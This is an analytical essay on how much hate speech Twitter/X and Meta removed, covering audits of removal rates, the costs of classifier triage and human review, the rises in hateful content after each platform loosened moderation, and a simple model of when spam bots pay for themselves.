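In the random samples for the eight languages, 706 of 240,000 tweets were hateful (0.29%), and 60 of those were violent. Scaled to all tweets in these languages, that is about 225,000 hateful tweets a day. A person who read 200 tweets a day in chronological order would see a hateful one roughly every two days. Hateful tweets were most common in French, where the same reader would see more than one a day.

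Five months later, 144 of the 706 tweets (20.4%) were gone. Twitter had suspended the accounts that posted 8.6% of the 706. Either Twitter or the users who posted them had deleted the other 11.8% individually.

People delete harmless tweets too, and Twitter suspends accounts for many reasons, so the 20.4% means little without a comparison. After adjusting for language and a few features of the tweets, hateful tweets were only 2.6 percentage points more likely to have disappeared than other tweets (95% confidence interval −0.4 to 5.6). Most of the 144 would probably have disappeared even if they had been harmless. Twitter suspended 8.4% of the users who had posted a hateful tweet and 8.2% of those who hadn't. But a more closely matched comparison, which also accounted for what else people posted that day, found that users who had posted hateful tweets had about 1.7 times the odds of suspension.

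Twitter acted much more often against other kinds of content than against hate speech. The last column below comes from a single model that also adjusts for account features.

| Kind of tweet | Gone after five months | Extra chance of removal, compared with a neutral tweet |
|---|---|---|
| Hate speech | 20.4% | +0.2 points |
| Adult content | 50.0% | +17 points |
| Scam | 56.5% | +29 points |

Tonneau and colleagues consider adult content a cleaner comparison than scams because their annotators agreed on it more often. But more than half of the adult tweets were in Turkish or Arabic, and in the other six languages only 24% were gone. In the four-country samples, the extra chance of removal was one percentage point for adult content but still 26 for scams. The comparison with scams is therefore more reliable than the one with adult content, although it rests on only 147 tweets.

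Twitter also didn't seem to prioritize the worst cases. Of the 60 violent tweets, 12 were gone, the same share as for the rest. One that was still online proposed eradicating indigenous people. With so few violent tweets, the audit could reliably detect only a gap of about 15 percentage points or more, so Twitter may have given them some priority that the audit missed. Tweets that all three annotators called hateful were no more likely to be gone than tweets that only one annotator called hateful. Hateful tweets with more engagement were, if anything, less likely to disappear, though this pattern was clear only in the language samples.

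Twitter reported that 68% of the tweets it removed in the first half of 2021 had fewer than 100 views before removal. This is weaker evidence of quick removal than it seems, because most tweets reach few people anyway. Two-thirds of the hateful tweets in the audit drew no engagement in their first ten minutes.

These numbers give an incomplete picture of Twitter before it loosened its rules, because the snapshot excludes anything Twitter removed within about ten minutes of posting. To estimate how much was missing, Tonneau and colleagues searched all 375 million tweets for nine phrases calling for the killing of a group, and found five genuine examples among 90 matches. They take this as a sign that Twitter removed little in those minutes, but the five remaining tweets can't show how many similar ones Twitter had already removed.

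Musk also owned the platform for more than three of the five months. The old team stayed for roughly the first month, when most removals probably happen, but the data don't show when each tweet disappeared. A single day may be unusual, so other estimates are valuable.

### Other estimates

Jiménez-Durán (2021), in *The Economics of Content Moderation*, had people label 10,000 random tweets from August 2020. Within a month, Twitter had removed the tweet or suspended its author in 3.6% of cases where most annotators called the tweet hateful, and in 9.1% of cases where all of them did. Tonneau and colleagues cite only the 3.6%, as evidence that their own low figure isn't specific to one day. This evidence is weak because fewer than 1% of the tweets were hateful, so both percentages are based on fewer than 100 tweets.

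In an experiment, Jiménez-Durán collected 6,000 tweets, nearly all containing slurs about disability, and reported a random half of them to Twitter. Reporting a tweet raised its chance of removal within three weeks from only about 2.1% to 3.5%, a 66% increase. Twitter also sent notices that it had found violations by another 6.6% of the reported accounts, though no penalty was visible from outside. It may have locked some of these accounts temporarily, so counting removed tweets understates enforcement.

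Twitter reported that it made users remove 1,527,442 items for hateful conduct in the first half of 2022. That is about 8,400 a day, or 4% of the 225,000 hateful tweets a day that the audit implies. Abril (2019) reported that in late 2018 Twitter punished just under 6% of the accounts that users had flagged for abuse, hate or violent threats. The two percentages aren't directly comparable, because the older one is a share of flagged accounts rather than hateful tweets, and some of the flags were presumably mistaken or malicious.

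Facebook's removal rate also seems to have been low. Employees estimated in March 2021 that the posts automated systems took down accounted for only 3% to 5% of hate speech views, according to Fox Business' *Facebook says AI will clean up the platform*, which carried part of a Wall Street Journal report. People often misquote this evidence. Tonneau and colleagues, for example, write that leaked documents show Facebook removing about 5% of hateful content in 2021, but the estimate covered only automated removals and measured views, not the amount of content. A company spokesman objected, in a Bloomberg report carried by the Daily Maverick, that the estimate left out posts removed by human reviewers and posts demoted in the feed. The company would not say how much it demoted.

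Facebook preferred other statistics. Rosen (2021), in *Hate Speech Prevalence Has Dropped by Almost 50% on Facebook*, wrote that hate speech made up only 0.05% of content views, and that Facebook had itself found over 97% of the hate speech it removed. Both numbers are consistent with the leaked one. For example, if users write 1,000 hateful posts and Facebook removes 50, 49 of which it found before anyone complained, it can report that it found 98% of the removed posts itself, even though 950 are still online. Rosen acknowledged that the 97% figure doesn't show what the company missed.

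| Source | What the figure covers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Tonneau and colleagues, 2022 | Hateful tweets gone after five months, whoever deleted them | 20.4% |
| Tonneau and colleagues, 2022 | Hateful tweets gone because Twitter suspended the author | 8.6% |
| Jiménez-Durán, 2020 | Hateful tweets removed, or their authors suspended, within a month | 3.6% to 9.1% |
| Twitter, early 2022 | Reported removals, divided by the audit's estimate of hateful tweets | about 4% |
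| Fox Business, on Facebook in 2021 | Views of hate speech that came from automatically removed posts | 3% to 5% |

For Twitter, a removal rate between 4% and 9% fits this evidence better than 20%. If users had kept posting as before, ending all removal would have increased visible hate speech by about 4% at the lower rate and 10% at the higher one. Even if Twitter itself had made every deletion in the audit, the increase would have been 26%. A much larger increase would need another cause, such as people posting more hate speech or Twitter switching off a fast filter that the snapshot couldn't detect.

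Users thought Twitter enforced its rules far more strictly than it did. Jiménez-Durán surveyed 3,000 American Twitter users, whose median guess was that Twitter acted on 36% of hateful tweets. A well-publicised loosening could therefore weaken deterrence more than the real removal rate would suggest.

### Could Twitter have caught more?

Tonneau and colleagues first tested what would happen if software made the decisions alone. For each language, they picked the best of several classifiers, which was always Perspective's identity-attack score. No cutoff gave both high precision and high recall. They measured performance by average precision, which averages precision over the cutoffs as recall rises. A perfect ranking scores 1, and a random one scores about 0.003 here because hate speech is so rare. Perspective scored 0.31 in French, 0.11 in English and 0.02 in Turkish. Its most common mistake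 was confusing hate speech with abuse that targets no protected group.

GPT-5.1, a general-purpose language model, caught most hateful tweets but flagged far more harmless ones. The test probably understates what language models can do. The model's instructions defined hate to include "subtle or implicit negativity" towards a group, which is broader than the Twitter policy the annotators followed. The model also received each tweet without the conversation around it.

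The classifiers were much more useful for triage. About half of the hateful tweets were among the 3.2% of tweets with the highest scores, so a reviewer who read only those would find one hateful tweet in roughly every 22, compared with one in 345 when reading at random. *HateDay* (2024), a companion paper on the same data, estimates that people would have to review at least 10% of all tweets to catch more than 80% of hate speech.

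Tonneau and colleagues then simulated a team of reviewers working down a ranked list. The share of tweets that such a team can read is

**share reviewed = (moderators × tweets per hour × hours per day) ÷ (reviewers per tweet × tweets per day)**

In the simulation, each moderator reviewed 100 tweets an hour for eight hours a day, and three moderators reviewed each tweet. Staff numbers came from X's autumn 2023 filing to the European Commission, which Fortune (2023) summarised as 2,294 moderators, including 81 who spoke German, 20 who spoke Spanish and 12 who spoke Arabic. The simulation assigned 31% of them to hate speech. For German, that leaves about 25 people, who could check about 6,700 of roughly 1.3 million tweets a day.

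Because there were so few reviewers, the simulation ranked tweets for review by multiplying each one's hatefulness score by the logarithm of one plus its early engagement. This helps because 11% of the hateful tweets drew 80% of the engagement. Even so, the reported staff would have prevented only 24.5% of exposure to hateful tweets on average across six languages, and almost none in Arabic, Spanish or Portuguese.

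Doing better would cost the following amounts in wages per year. The percentages are shares of Twitter's 2021 revenue of $5.08 billion.

| Goal | English | German | All eight languages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prevent 80% of exposure, three reviewers per tweet | 1.3% | $20.7 million | 7.9% |
| Prevent 80% of exposure, one reviewer per tweet | 0.4% | $6.9 million | 2.6% |
| Review 80% of hateful tweets, three reviewers per tweet | 8.2% | $13.6 million | 16.6% |

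### Was money or technology the obstacle?

Tonneau and colleagues conclude that persistent hate "reflects resource allocation, not technical limits". They note that 1.3% of revenue is far below the maximum fine under Britain's Online Safety Act, which is 10% of global turnover. The comparison shows that a platform could afford the spending, but the threat of a fine gives it little reason to spend the money unless it expects regulators to impose fines that large. Germany's NetzDG law was in force at the time, yet hateful tweets in German were no more likely to disappear than those in other languages.

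The case for triage is only as strong as the simulation, which handles timing in a way that favors triage. It ranks tweets by their engagement in the first ten minutes and then counts that same engagement as prevented, although it had already happened. The result holds for later exposure only if later readers are spread across tweets much as the early ones were. A tweet with no early engagement scores zero, so it goes to the bottom of the list even if it becomes popular that evening. Nextdoor's slow first filter showed that delay matters in practice.

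The simulated reviewers also catch every hateful tweet that reaches them, whereas the real annotators agreed only moderately. The cost estimates could be too high, because they are based on three reviewers per tweet, which is more than platforms normally use, or too low, because they include wages but not training, management or software.

Comparing the simulation with what Twitter did supports their conclusion better than the costs do. The simulation uses staff numbers from after the layoffs, so Twitter probably had more reviewers in September 2022 than it assumes. X told Australia's online safety regulator that it had cut the moderators it employed directly by more than half since October 2022, according to the eSafety Commissioner's *Report reveals the extent of deep cuts to safety staff*. Even the smaller German team could have reviewed about a quarter of hateful German tweets with a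 freely available classifier, but only 16% of hateful German tweets disappeared, including those that users deleted themselves. Twitter seems to have been using its reviewers for other things, or using them badly.

Leaked documents show that Facebook was weighing the same costs. In 2019 it was spending about $104 million a year, or 0.15% of its revenue, on reviewing hate speech complaints, the Daily Maverick reported. Thalen's *Leaked docs show how Facebook tries to keep costs down* quotes an internal 2019 report that called hate speech "clearly the most expensive problem" in moderation and discussed reviewing fewer complaints. Facebook denied making cuts and said its teams were spending more hours on hate speech every year.

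CNN (2021) reported that the documents attributed the low removal rate to there being too many posts for human reviewers and to algorithms struggling when the meaning depended on context. In 2019 a Facebook engineer doubted that automated removal could get beyond 10% to 20% of hate speech views without "a major change in strategy". Hiring many more people to review the posts the software ranks highest would be such a change, so the engineer's doubt doesn't refute Tonneau and colleagues.

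Their conclusion is much less convincing for Arabic and Turkish, where the classifiers perform worst. Arabic would need at least ten times as many moderators as German to get a similar result. Preventing 80% of exposure in all eight languages would take 21,665 moderators working on hate speech alone, more than nine times X's entire reported staff. A better classifier would reduce that number, so technical limits are a large part of why moderation costs so much in these languages.

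Stricter enforcement has another drawback that the audit doesn't measure. In a sample of five million political tweets from the United States, *The Content Moderator's Dilemma* finds that removing toxic tweets significantly changes the mix of content that remains. Removing only hate speech would affect far fewer tweets, if reviewers can distinguish it from content that is merely offensive.

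## Did hate speech rise after Twitter and Meta loosened moderation?

By the measures available to outsiders, hate speech rose on both platforms. English posts containing slurs rose by about half on Twitter, and hateful comments addressed to members of Congress rose more than fourfold on Facebook. It is much harder to tell how much of either rise looser moderation caused, because both companies changed several settings at once while American politics was changing too.

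### What changed at Twitter

Besides losing most of its staff, Twitter restored Donald Trump's account and dropped its policy on Covid-19 misinformation soon after the purchase, according to the 2023 audit by Hickey and colleagues. It also restored several influential accounts it had suspended for promoting hate. In April 2023 it deleted protections for transgender people from its hateful conduct policy. That change came more than five months after the purchase, so it can't explain anything that happened in the first winter.

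Users had warning that Twitter might loosen moderation, because Musk was publicly bidding for the company by April 2022, six months before he took control, and promised fewer restrictions on speech.

On 23 November 2022, Musk claimed that views of hate speech on Twitter had spiked after he bought the company and then dropped below their earlier level. On 2 December he wrote that they "continue to decline, despite significant user growth". He didn't reveal how Twitter had identified the hate speech.

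### Counting slurs before and after the purchase

The longest independent comparison is the 2025 study by Hickey and colleagues, which covers 1 January 2022 to 9 June 2023, including Musk's whole time as chief executive. For each day, they picked five random five-minute windows and collected English posts containing a word from the slur list they had built for their 2023 audit. They left out one word on the list, an insult about intelligence that people often used without attacking any group. They then used Perspective to remove posts that were pornographic or not toxic enough.

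The researchers counted every repost as a separate post, reasoning that a slur shared 50 times does more damage than one shared once. A single viral post that the filter wrongly flagged as hate speech could therefore inflate the count, so they read every repost that appeared more than 40 times and removed the harmless ones.

Slurs might have risen only because people were posting more of everything. To check, the researchers collected a baseline of posts containing the words "thing", "any" or "tell". The table gives their estimated weekly averages for the whole platform.

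| | Before the purchase | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hateful posts | 2,179 | 3,246 | about +50% |
| Baseline posts | 17.0 million | 18.4 million | +8% |
| Posts with a homophobic slur | 1,310 | 1,737 | +33% |
| Posts with a racist slur | 579 | 822 | +42% |
| Posts with a transphobic slur | 115 | 418 | about +260% |
| Likes on hateful posts | 4,158 | 7,066 | +70% |
| Likes per hateful post | 2.4 | 2.7 | +13% |

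Relative to the baseline, hateful posts rose by about 39%. Hateful posts still rose overall in every variation Hickey and colleagues tried. Leaving out the worst week gave a rise of 44%, and using Perspective's identity-attack score or ignoring reposts again gave about 50%. The evidence is weakest for homophobic posts, whose rise was no longer statistically significant when they both used the identity-attack score and ignored reposts. Many of these posts consisted of a username followed by a slur, and Perspective scored them as toxic but not as attacks on an identity.

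The estimates are less precise than they look. Sampling 25 minutes a day captures about one fifty-eighth of a week's posts, so the average of 2,179 is based on about 38 collected posts a week. The average for transphobic slurs is based on two. Over 43 weeks, that is enough to establish a large rise in transphobic slurs, but the estimate of 260% could easily have been 200% or 350%. Transphobic posts made up only about a twentieth of hateful posts before the purchase but account for nearly a third of the increase.

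The slur list also catches only a small part of hate speech. It matched about 310 hateful posts a day before the purchase, whereas the audit by Tonneau and colleagues implies about 225,000 a day across eight languages. Part of the rise may come from users switching from coded words to plain slurs.

### Did people see more of it?

Likes per hateful post rose 13%, compared with about 7% for baseline posts. If X's policy of "freedom of speech, not freedom of reach" had worked, hateful posts should have lost likes relative to baseline posts. Total likes on hateful posts rose 70%, almost exactly the combined effect of 50% more posts and 13% more likes per post, so most of the growth in exposure came from the larger number of hateful posts. There is little sign that X's feed promoted hateful posts any more or less than before.

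This evidence is weaker than the evidence on posts. The sample contained only about 70 likes a week on hateful posts before the purchase, and the 13% rise is on the edge of statistical significance. Reposts of hateful posts showed no significant change. The paper's figures for likes are also inconsistent. The abstract reports that likes on hateful posts doubled. The paper gives the rise in baseline likes as 4% in one place and 24% in another, while its weekly totals imply 32%.

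Likes measure approval as well as exposure. Some users left for Mastodon and other networks after the purchase. If they were the ones most bothered by slurs, the remaining audience would give a hateful post more likes for the same number of views. So the likes make Musk's claim less believable but don't strictly disprove it, and the claim covered only the first few weeks anyway. Musk also offered no method that anyone could check.

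### Why the purchase may not have caused the rise

Slurs started to rise just before Musk bought Twitter, while the old rules and staff were still in place. Hickey and colleagues suggest that users were anticipating looser moderation. This is plausible because users had greatly overestimated how much hate speech Twitter removed, and an expected change of owner could quickly correct that impression. But the early rise could also have had causes unrelated to moderation, such as the campaign for the November 2022 US midterm elections.

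The biggest spike came in April 2023, after the beer brand Bud Light ran an advert with Dylan Mulvaney, a transgender woman, and opponents organised a boycott. Twitter deleted its protections for transgender people the same month, and a count of slurs can't show how much each event contributed. Hickey and colleagues left out the peak week for each category of slur, so the 260% doesn't come from that one week, but the boycott lasted longer than a week and could still have contributed.

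Twitter cut off the researchers' access to its data partway through the study. Their baseline for 2023 comes from one five-minute sample a day instead of five a day, and they had to exclude December 2022 from the baseline. The series stops in June 2023, so it can't show whether the rise lasted.

Hickey and colleagues don't attribute the rise to any policy because they don't know what X changed internally or when. Their study is good evidence that overt hate speech in English became more common around the time of the purchase and stayed that way for at least seven months. A comparison with another platform exposed to the same elections and beer advert, but without a new owner, would give much stronger evidence about the cause.

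Later evidence about X mostly concerns what it leaves online. The Center for the Study of Organized Hate's *X's Enforcement Gaps on Dehumanization and Threats of Violence Against Muslims* (October 2026) reported that X enforced its rules inconsistently against anti-Muslim dehumanization and violent threats. Twitter already left most hate speech online in September 2022, so such findings don't show that enforcement got worse.

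### Studies of the first weeks

Two studies looked more closely at the months around the purchase, and both found jumps that are probably exaggerated.

In the 2023 audit, Hickey and colleagues followed 195 people who had posted hateful tweets between 1 October and 29 November 2022. The hateful share of these users' tweets quadrupled immediately after the purchase, then fell back but usually stayed above the highest level of the month before. A rise within the same people's tweets would normally be good evidence of changed behaviour, because new or restored accounts couldn't produce it. But if hateful tweets were more common in November, for whatever reason, most of the 195 would have been selected for something they wrote that month, which would make the jump look bigger than it was.

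The audit also estimated the volume of hateful tweets throughout 2022 and found that it roughly doubled after the purchase. The later study found a smaller increase of 50%, partly because it left out the insult about intelligence. The audit took its tweets from Twitter's archive, where older tweets had had more time to disappear, which would also exaggerate the increase. This bias is probably small, since ordinary tweets disappear at almost the same rate as hateful ones and the volume of baseline tweets stayed stable.

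In *X-posing Free Speech*, Arun, Chhatani and colleagues (2024) searched for all English tweets, excluding reposts, that contained any of 32 slurs in the month before the purchase and the month after, and found 1,008,111. They report that tweets containing these words rose by 32.8%, but the daily averages they give for hateful tweets, 15,337 before and 16,658 after, amount to a rise of only 9%.

The smaller figure is more credible as a measure of volume. Thirty-one days at each of the two daily averages, plus one ordinary day for the announcement, add up to almost exactly the million tweets the researchers collected. The larger figure may be an average across the slurs, which would give rare slurs as much weight as common ones.

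The two studies compare different periods, which may help explain why one found a 9% rise and the other 50%. If slurs began to rise before Musk took over, the month before the purchase already had more of them than usual, so using it as the baseline hides part of the increase. The studies also use different word lists. The list in *X-posing Free Speech* includes an insult for communists, who aren't a protected group, and the paper counts slurs without a toxicity filter.

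Arun and colleagues also studied 6,168 users who had posted at least three hateful tweets in the two months, and found that the hateful share of their original tweets rose by 32.6%. Among specific categories of hate, the rise ranged from 23% for sexism to 53% for attacks on disability. It was smaller for miscellaneous hate. This group has the same selection problem as the 195 users in the earlier audit.

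Arun and colleagues used 7,385 hateful tweets by these users to build a network, adding a link whenever one user reposted another. The network gained 1,793 links a day before the purchase and 4,814 a day after it, and separate clusters joined up. This suggests that hateful posts reached more people through reposts, which Hickey and colleagues couldn't detect in their much smaller sample. It could also mean that a few popular accounts were reposted unusually often that month. Like Hickey's team, Arun and colleagues say they can't separate the effect of looser moderation from that of news and public debate about the takeover.

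### What Meta changed, and its argument for doing so

Meta loosened moderation on Facebook and Instagram in January 2025 under the slogan "More Speech and Fewer Mistakes". It changed at least four settings:

- It switched off many of the automated systems that searched for violations and relied more on users' reports. Security Management's *Violent Threats on Facebook Quadruple Against U.S. Congressmen After Meta Cuts Back* lists the affected areas as violence and incitement, hateful conduct, and bullying and harassment.
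- It narrowed its rules on what people may say about gender and sexual identity.
- It replaced its American fact-checkers with Community Notes, a system in which users write and rate corrections.
- It began recommending political posts again, after years of limiting them.

Many people saw this as an attempt to please the incoming Trump administration, according to *Watchdog*, a report by the news agency AFP in The Star. Platformer's *Meta surrenders to the right on speech* adds that Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, had found that years of stricter policies won the company no goodwill from either party. But there can still be a good argument for a policy adopted for political reasons.

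Meta argued that its systems removed too many harmless posts. Joel Kaplan, its head of global affairs, said the company had been "over-enforcing" its rules, according to WIRED's *Meta Changed Its Speech Rules. Then Threats Against Politicians Skyrocketed*. When it announced the changes, Meta estimated that one or two of every ten removals might have been mistakes.

When hate speech is rare, even a good classifier flags many harmless posts. Relying on users' reports avoids many of these errors, since people seldom report a joke between friends.

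In reducing mistaken removals, Meta also stopped removing many real violations. Ynetnews' *Meta reduced content moderation and threats of violence, hate speech jumped fourfold* cites Meta's transparency reports, which show that automatic removals fell from 35 million in the six months before the change to 17.2 million in the six months after. If two in ten of the original removals were mistakes, the upper end of Meta's estimate, and Meta stopped making all of those mistakes, it avoided 7 million wrongful removals but left up 10.8 million posts that violated its old rules. Under the less generous assumptions that one in ten removals was a mistake and that mistakes were equally common among the removals Meta stopped and those it continued, it left up nine violations for each mistake it avoided.

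(Meta's error estimate covered removals of all kinds, and its error rate for hate speech may have been higher. Some of the posts also stopped being violations when the rules narrowed.)

Meta later reported that enforcement mistakes in the United States had fallen by about half between the end of 2024 and early 2025. Automatic removals also fell by roughly half, so we would expect about that many fewer mistakes even if the error rate had stayed the same. To show that its enforcement had become more accurate, Meta would need to show that a smaller share of its removals were mistakes.

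User reports rose from 3 million to 3.5 million. Even if every additional report had led to a removal, that would have replaced less than 3% of the automatic removals Meta stopped making. Someone who thinks a wrongful removal is ten times as bad as a hateful post left online could still prefer the new system. Meta's slogan leaves out this tradeoff because it refers only to wrongful removals.

### Abuse of members of Congress on Facebook

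The largest study of what happened after Meta loosened moderation is *Safety Off*, published on 9 June 2026 by the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group that has called on Meta to restore its protections. The study analysed nearly 8 million Facebook comments directed at 100 members of the House of Representatives, 50 from each party, in the six months before and after the change. Two OpenAI language models, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5.1, classified the comments.

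The headline finding was that violent threats and hateful comments had each quadrupled. Ynetnews reports that the total number of comments also grew, from 2.2 million to 5.6 million. The last three columns below show the centre's counts divided by those totals.

| Kind of comment | Before | After | Growth in number | Per 10,000 comments, before | Per 10,000 comments, after | Growth in share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
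| Violent threats | 1,800 | 7,600 | 4.2 times | 8 | 14 | 1.7 times |
| Hateful comments | 6,900 | 30,000 | 4.3 times | 31 | 54 | 1.7 times |
| Bullying and harassment | 15,700 | 39,900 | 2.5 times | 71 | 71 | none |
| All abusive comments | 24,000 | 78,000 | 3.3 times | 109 | 139 | 1.3 times |

More than half of the growth in hateful comments therefore came from a 2.5-fold increase in total comments. The number of hateful comments matters more to the politicians than their share of the total, because four times as many death threats would be worse for them even if polite replies also quadrupled. The share is the better measure of the effect of weaker enforcement.

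Even the share could have risen for other reasons. Once Facebook recommended political posts again, a congresswoman's posts would have reached more people beyond her followers, including opponents, who write more abuse. This change in ranking could have caused some of the increase even if Meta had not changed what it removed.

A more hostile audience probably isn't the full explanation. It should also have bullied politicians more, but bullying didn't rise as a share of comments. Cutting back moderation may have had more effect on hateful comments and threats because Meta had previously removed a larger share of them than of bullying. The bullying count may also be less reliable, because bullying is hard to distinguish from fierce criticism.

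### Errors, timing and politics

The centre checked a sample of its results by hand and reported an accuracy of about 79%. This most likely means that 79% of the flagged comments were abusive. It can't mean that the models judged 79% of all comments correctly, because they would then have made about 460,000 errors in the first period alone, when they flagged only 24,000 comments.

Errors at that rate don't undermine the finding of a rise. If the same small fraction of harmless comments was wrongly flagged in both periods, about 18,000 of the flagged comments were truly abusive in the first period and about 63,000 in the second. That is 3.5 times as many, slightly more than the uncorrected 3.3.

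When the centre collected the comments could matter more. If it collected both periods' comments at the same time, Facebook, commenters and politicians' staff had six more months to remove or hide the older ones, which would make the earlier period look calmer than it was. Meta can also remove comments long after they were posted. Ynetnews reports that many of the comments the centre used as evidence disappeared shortly before the study came out.

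Political events may have affected the amount of abuse in both periods. The six months before the change included the 2024 presidential election and the first attempt to kill Trump, so abuse might have been expected to fall afterwards. But the next six months included Trump's return to office and the first fights over how he used his power. Threats against Trump in the comments rose from 800 to 1,900, a slightly slower rate of growth than for all comments. The total number of abusive comments also partly reflects how often particular members were in the news. Marjorie Taylor Greene, then a Republican congresswoman from Georgia, received the largest number among the 100 members, according to WIRED.

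An election can produce a surge like this without any loosening of moderation. Christopher reports in *Midterms highlight rise in hate speech* that the same group found, in a later analysis, that violent threats and wishes of harm against ten candidates on X rose fivefold before the November 2026 midterms. X had loosened its moderation years earlier, so the campaign is the more obvious cause.

A smaller study also found a rise, but it adds little to the one on Congress. ADL, an American organisation that campaigns against antisemitism, collected 337,763 comments from the Facebook pages of 30 Jewish members of Congress and found that antisemitic harassment rose nearly fivefold. It began collecting on 1 January 2025, so only about a week of its data comes from before Meta's announcement, and that week includes New Year's Day.

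### Meta's reply

Meta responded to the Congress study by saying that "the prevalence of hateful conduct did not increase throughout 2025", The Star reports. Meta's May 2025 quarterly report had also described the effect of the changes as minimal, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Harmful content surges on Meta platforms after policy rollbacks, report says*. The advocacy groups behind a user survey objected that this description didn't match the targeted hate and harassment people were experiencing. Meta also denies that its changes increased antisemitic content, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Meta rejects claims 2025 policy changes fueled rise in antisemitic content*.

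Meta's statement and the centre's counts can both be correct. Meta usually measures prevalence as a share of views, and abuse of politicians is too small a part of the total to affect it. If two billion people each see 100 items a day on Facebook, they generate about 36 trillion views in six months. At the 0.05% prevalence Meta reported in 2021, about 18 billion of those views would be of hate speech. If the 23,000 additional hateful comments on the politicians' posts each got 1,000 views, a generous estimate, they would add 23 million. Views of hate speech would rise by about an eighth of 1%, which is too little to change the published figure.

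So the average can stay stable while abuse gets much worse for people who attract a lot of it. A fourfold increase in abuse of 100 politicians therefore doesn't show that the average user saw more hate speech.

The definition is a bigger problem for Meta's figure. Meta narrowed its rule on hateful conduct at the start of the period, so posts that the new rule permits no longer count. If the number of hateful posts had stayed the same, measured prevalence should have fallen. A stable figure could therefore mean that hateful posts increased. Meta could settle this by having reviewers label samples from 2024 and 2025 under the old rule and publishing both results.

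### How much of the rise could come from removing less?

Visible abuse is what people post minus what the platform removes, so between two periods

**growth in visible abuse = growth in posting × (1 − share removed after) ÷ (1 − share removed before)**

The next table shows how much of a rise weaker removal could explain at different starting rates, and how much extra posting it would take to explain the rest. The figures are calculated from the formula and don't appear in any of the studies.

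| Share removed before | Largest rise from ending all removal | Extra posting needed for a 50% rise | Extra posting needed for a fourfold total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4% | 4% | 44% | 284% |
| 9% | 10% | 37% | 264% |
| 20% | 25% | 20% | 220% |
| 33% | 50% | none | 167% |
| 75% | 300% | none | none |

On Twitter, about 20% of hateful posts disappeared within five months, and Twitter itself probably removed between 4% and 9%. A 50% rise would therefore mean that people posted at least 20% more hate speech, and more likely around 40% more. Posting of all kinds grew by 8%, so hate speech would have grown by between 11% and 33% relative to posting overall. These figures assume that Twitter stopped removing hate speech entirely. If it kept removing some, people must have posted even more.

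Posting may have increased for several reasons, which can't be separated by counting posts. Existing users may have become bolder, the suspended users whom Twitter readmitted may have started posting again, and new users may have joined because they liked the new owner. A midterm election or a boycott also adds posts. Only some of these are effects of looser moderation. The rise just before the purchase came almost entirely from more posting, because the old rules were still in force.

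If people kept posting hateful comments on Facebook at the same rate, a fourfold rise in those left visible would require Meta to have removed 75% of them before January 2025 and none afterwards. Meta still made about half as many automatic removals as before. If the share it removed also halved, the earlier share would have to have been 86%. A leaked estimate from 2021 is far lower, even allowing for several years of better software: automatic removals dealt with 3% to 5% of hate speech views.

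Because the total number of comments also grew, it is fairer to compare the share that were hateful, which rose 1.7-fold. For weaker removal alone to explain that rise, Meta would need to have removed 41% of hateful comments before and none after, or 59% before and half that share after. This is less far-fetched, particularly if Meta protected politicians' pages better than the rest of Facebook, but the required removal rates before the change are still far above any published estimate of what the company removed.

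These calculations combine mismatched samples. The 20% comes from posts in eight languages that trained annotators judged hateful, many of them without a slur, while the 50% rise comes from English posts with a slur. Filters find slurs more easily than other hate speech, and the 20% leaves out anything Twitter removed within ten minutes. If Twitter had been removing a third of English posts with slurs and then stopped, that alone could explain the 50% rise. Jiménez-Durán's experiment makes this unlikely, because nearly all the tweets in his unreported group contained a slur, and Twitter removed only about 2% of the group within three weeks. But those slurs were about disability, and Twitter may have treated them more leniently than racist ones.

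## Does looser moderation bring more bots?

During his bid for Twitter, Musk promised to loosen its speech rules and to "defeat the spam bots or die trying". The promises are compatible because a platform can let people say more while making it harder for software to open accounts. But platforms often change their speech and bot policies at the same time, so if bots increase after speech rules are loosened, the new rules aren't necessarily the cause.

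### Speech rules and account controls

Account controls, such as fees and identity checks, affect most bots more than speech rules do. A bot can advertise a betting site without using slurs, so its operator gains nothing when a platform permits slurs. The operator cares more about what accounts cost to open, how long they last and how much each one earns.

X's written rules largely separate action against bots from content moderation. Fernández (2026), writing to British MPs on X's behalf in *Follow-ups from March Committee hearing*, says the company's authenticity policy prohibits practices including unauthorised automation, fake personas, bulk posting, fake engagement and opening a new account to get around a ban. X can enforce these rules without judging opinions. Meta (2026) likewise told MPs that when it removes covert networks it looks at "behaviour, not content".

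Content moderation and account controls partly overlap. Some bots post hate speech, and they last longer if the platform stops removing it. The same employees may also enforce both kinds of rule. In their 2023 audit, Hickey and colleagues suggested that most kinds of bot became more common after the purchase because the workers who normally removed them had left. Layoffs like these weaken account controls even if nobody intended that.

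### When a bot pays for itself

Suppose an account brings in *r* dollars a day and its posts cost *g* dollars a day to produce. The platform has a chance *h* of removing it on any given day, and it costs *c* dollars to set up. Then

**expected profit per account = (*r* − *g*)/*h* − *c***

An account with a constant daily chance *h* of removal lasts 1/*h* days on average. The operator gains *r* − *g* on each of those days and pays *c* once. The amounts in the table are illustrative and don't describe any real platform. Revenue is $0.05 a day and the set-up cost is $0.15 throughout.

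| Case | Daily content cost *g* | Daily chance of removal *h* | Expected profit | Set-up cost that would wipe out the profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | $0.03 | 10% | $0.05 | $0.20 |
| Half the chance of removal | $0.03 | 5% | $0.25 | $0.40 |
| Nearly free content | $0.001 | 10% | $0.34 | $0.49 |
| Both changes | $0.001 | 5% | $0.83 | $0.98 |

Initially, the account lasts ten days, clears two cents a day and makes an overall profit of five cents. Halving the chance of removal adds 20 cents to that profit, and cheap content adds 29 cents. Together they add 78 cents, because a longer life is worth more when each day is more profitable. So weakening account controls gives operators a bigger incentive now that language models can write posts for almost nothing than it would have ten years ago.

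Cheap content also makes it much harder to defeat bots by deleting them. At the starting point, the platform could make bots unprofitable by raising the daily chance of removal from 10% to just over 13%. With nearly free content, it would have to raise that chance to about a third. A one-off charge of $1 per account would make bots unprofitable in all four cases without any detection, but it would also keep out people who can't pay or don't want to give a social network their card details.

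Speech rules affect this calculation only through *h*, and only for bots whose posts break them.

### What the model leaves out

The model treats revenue as fixed, but bots compete for the same readers. If profit per account rises, more operators join, each account gets less attention, and revenue falls until another account is barely worth opening. Profit in the last row of the table is about 17 times that in the first, but that doesn't mean there would be 17 times as many bots.

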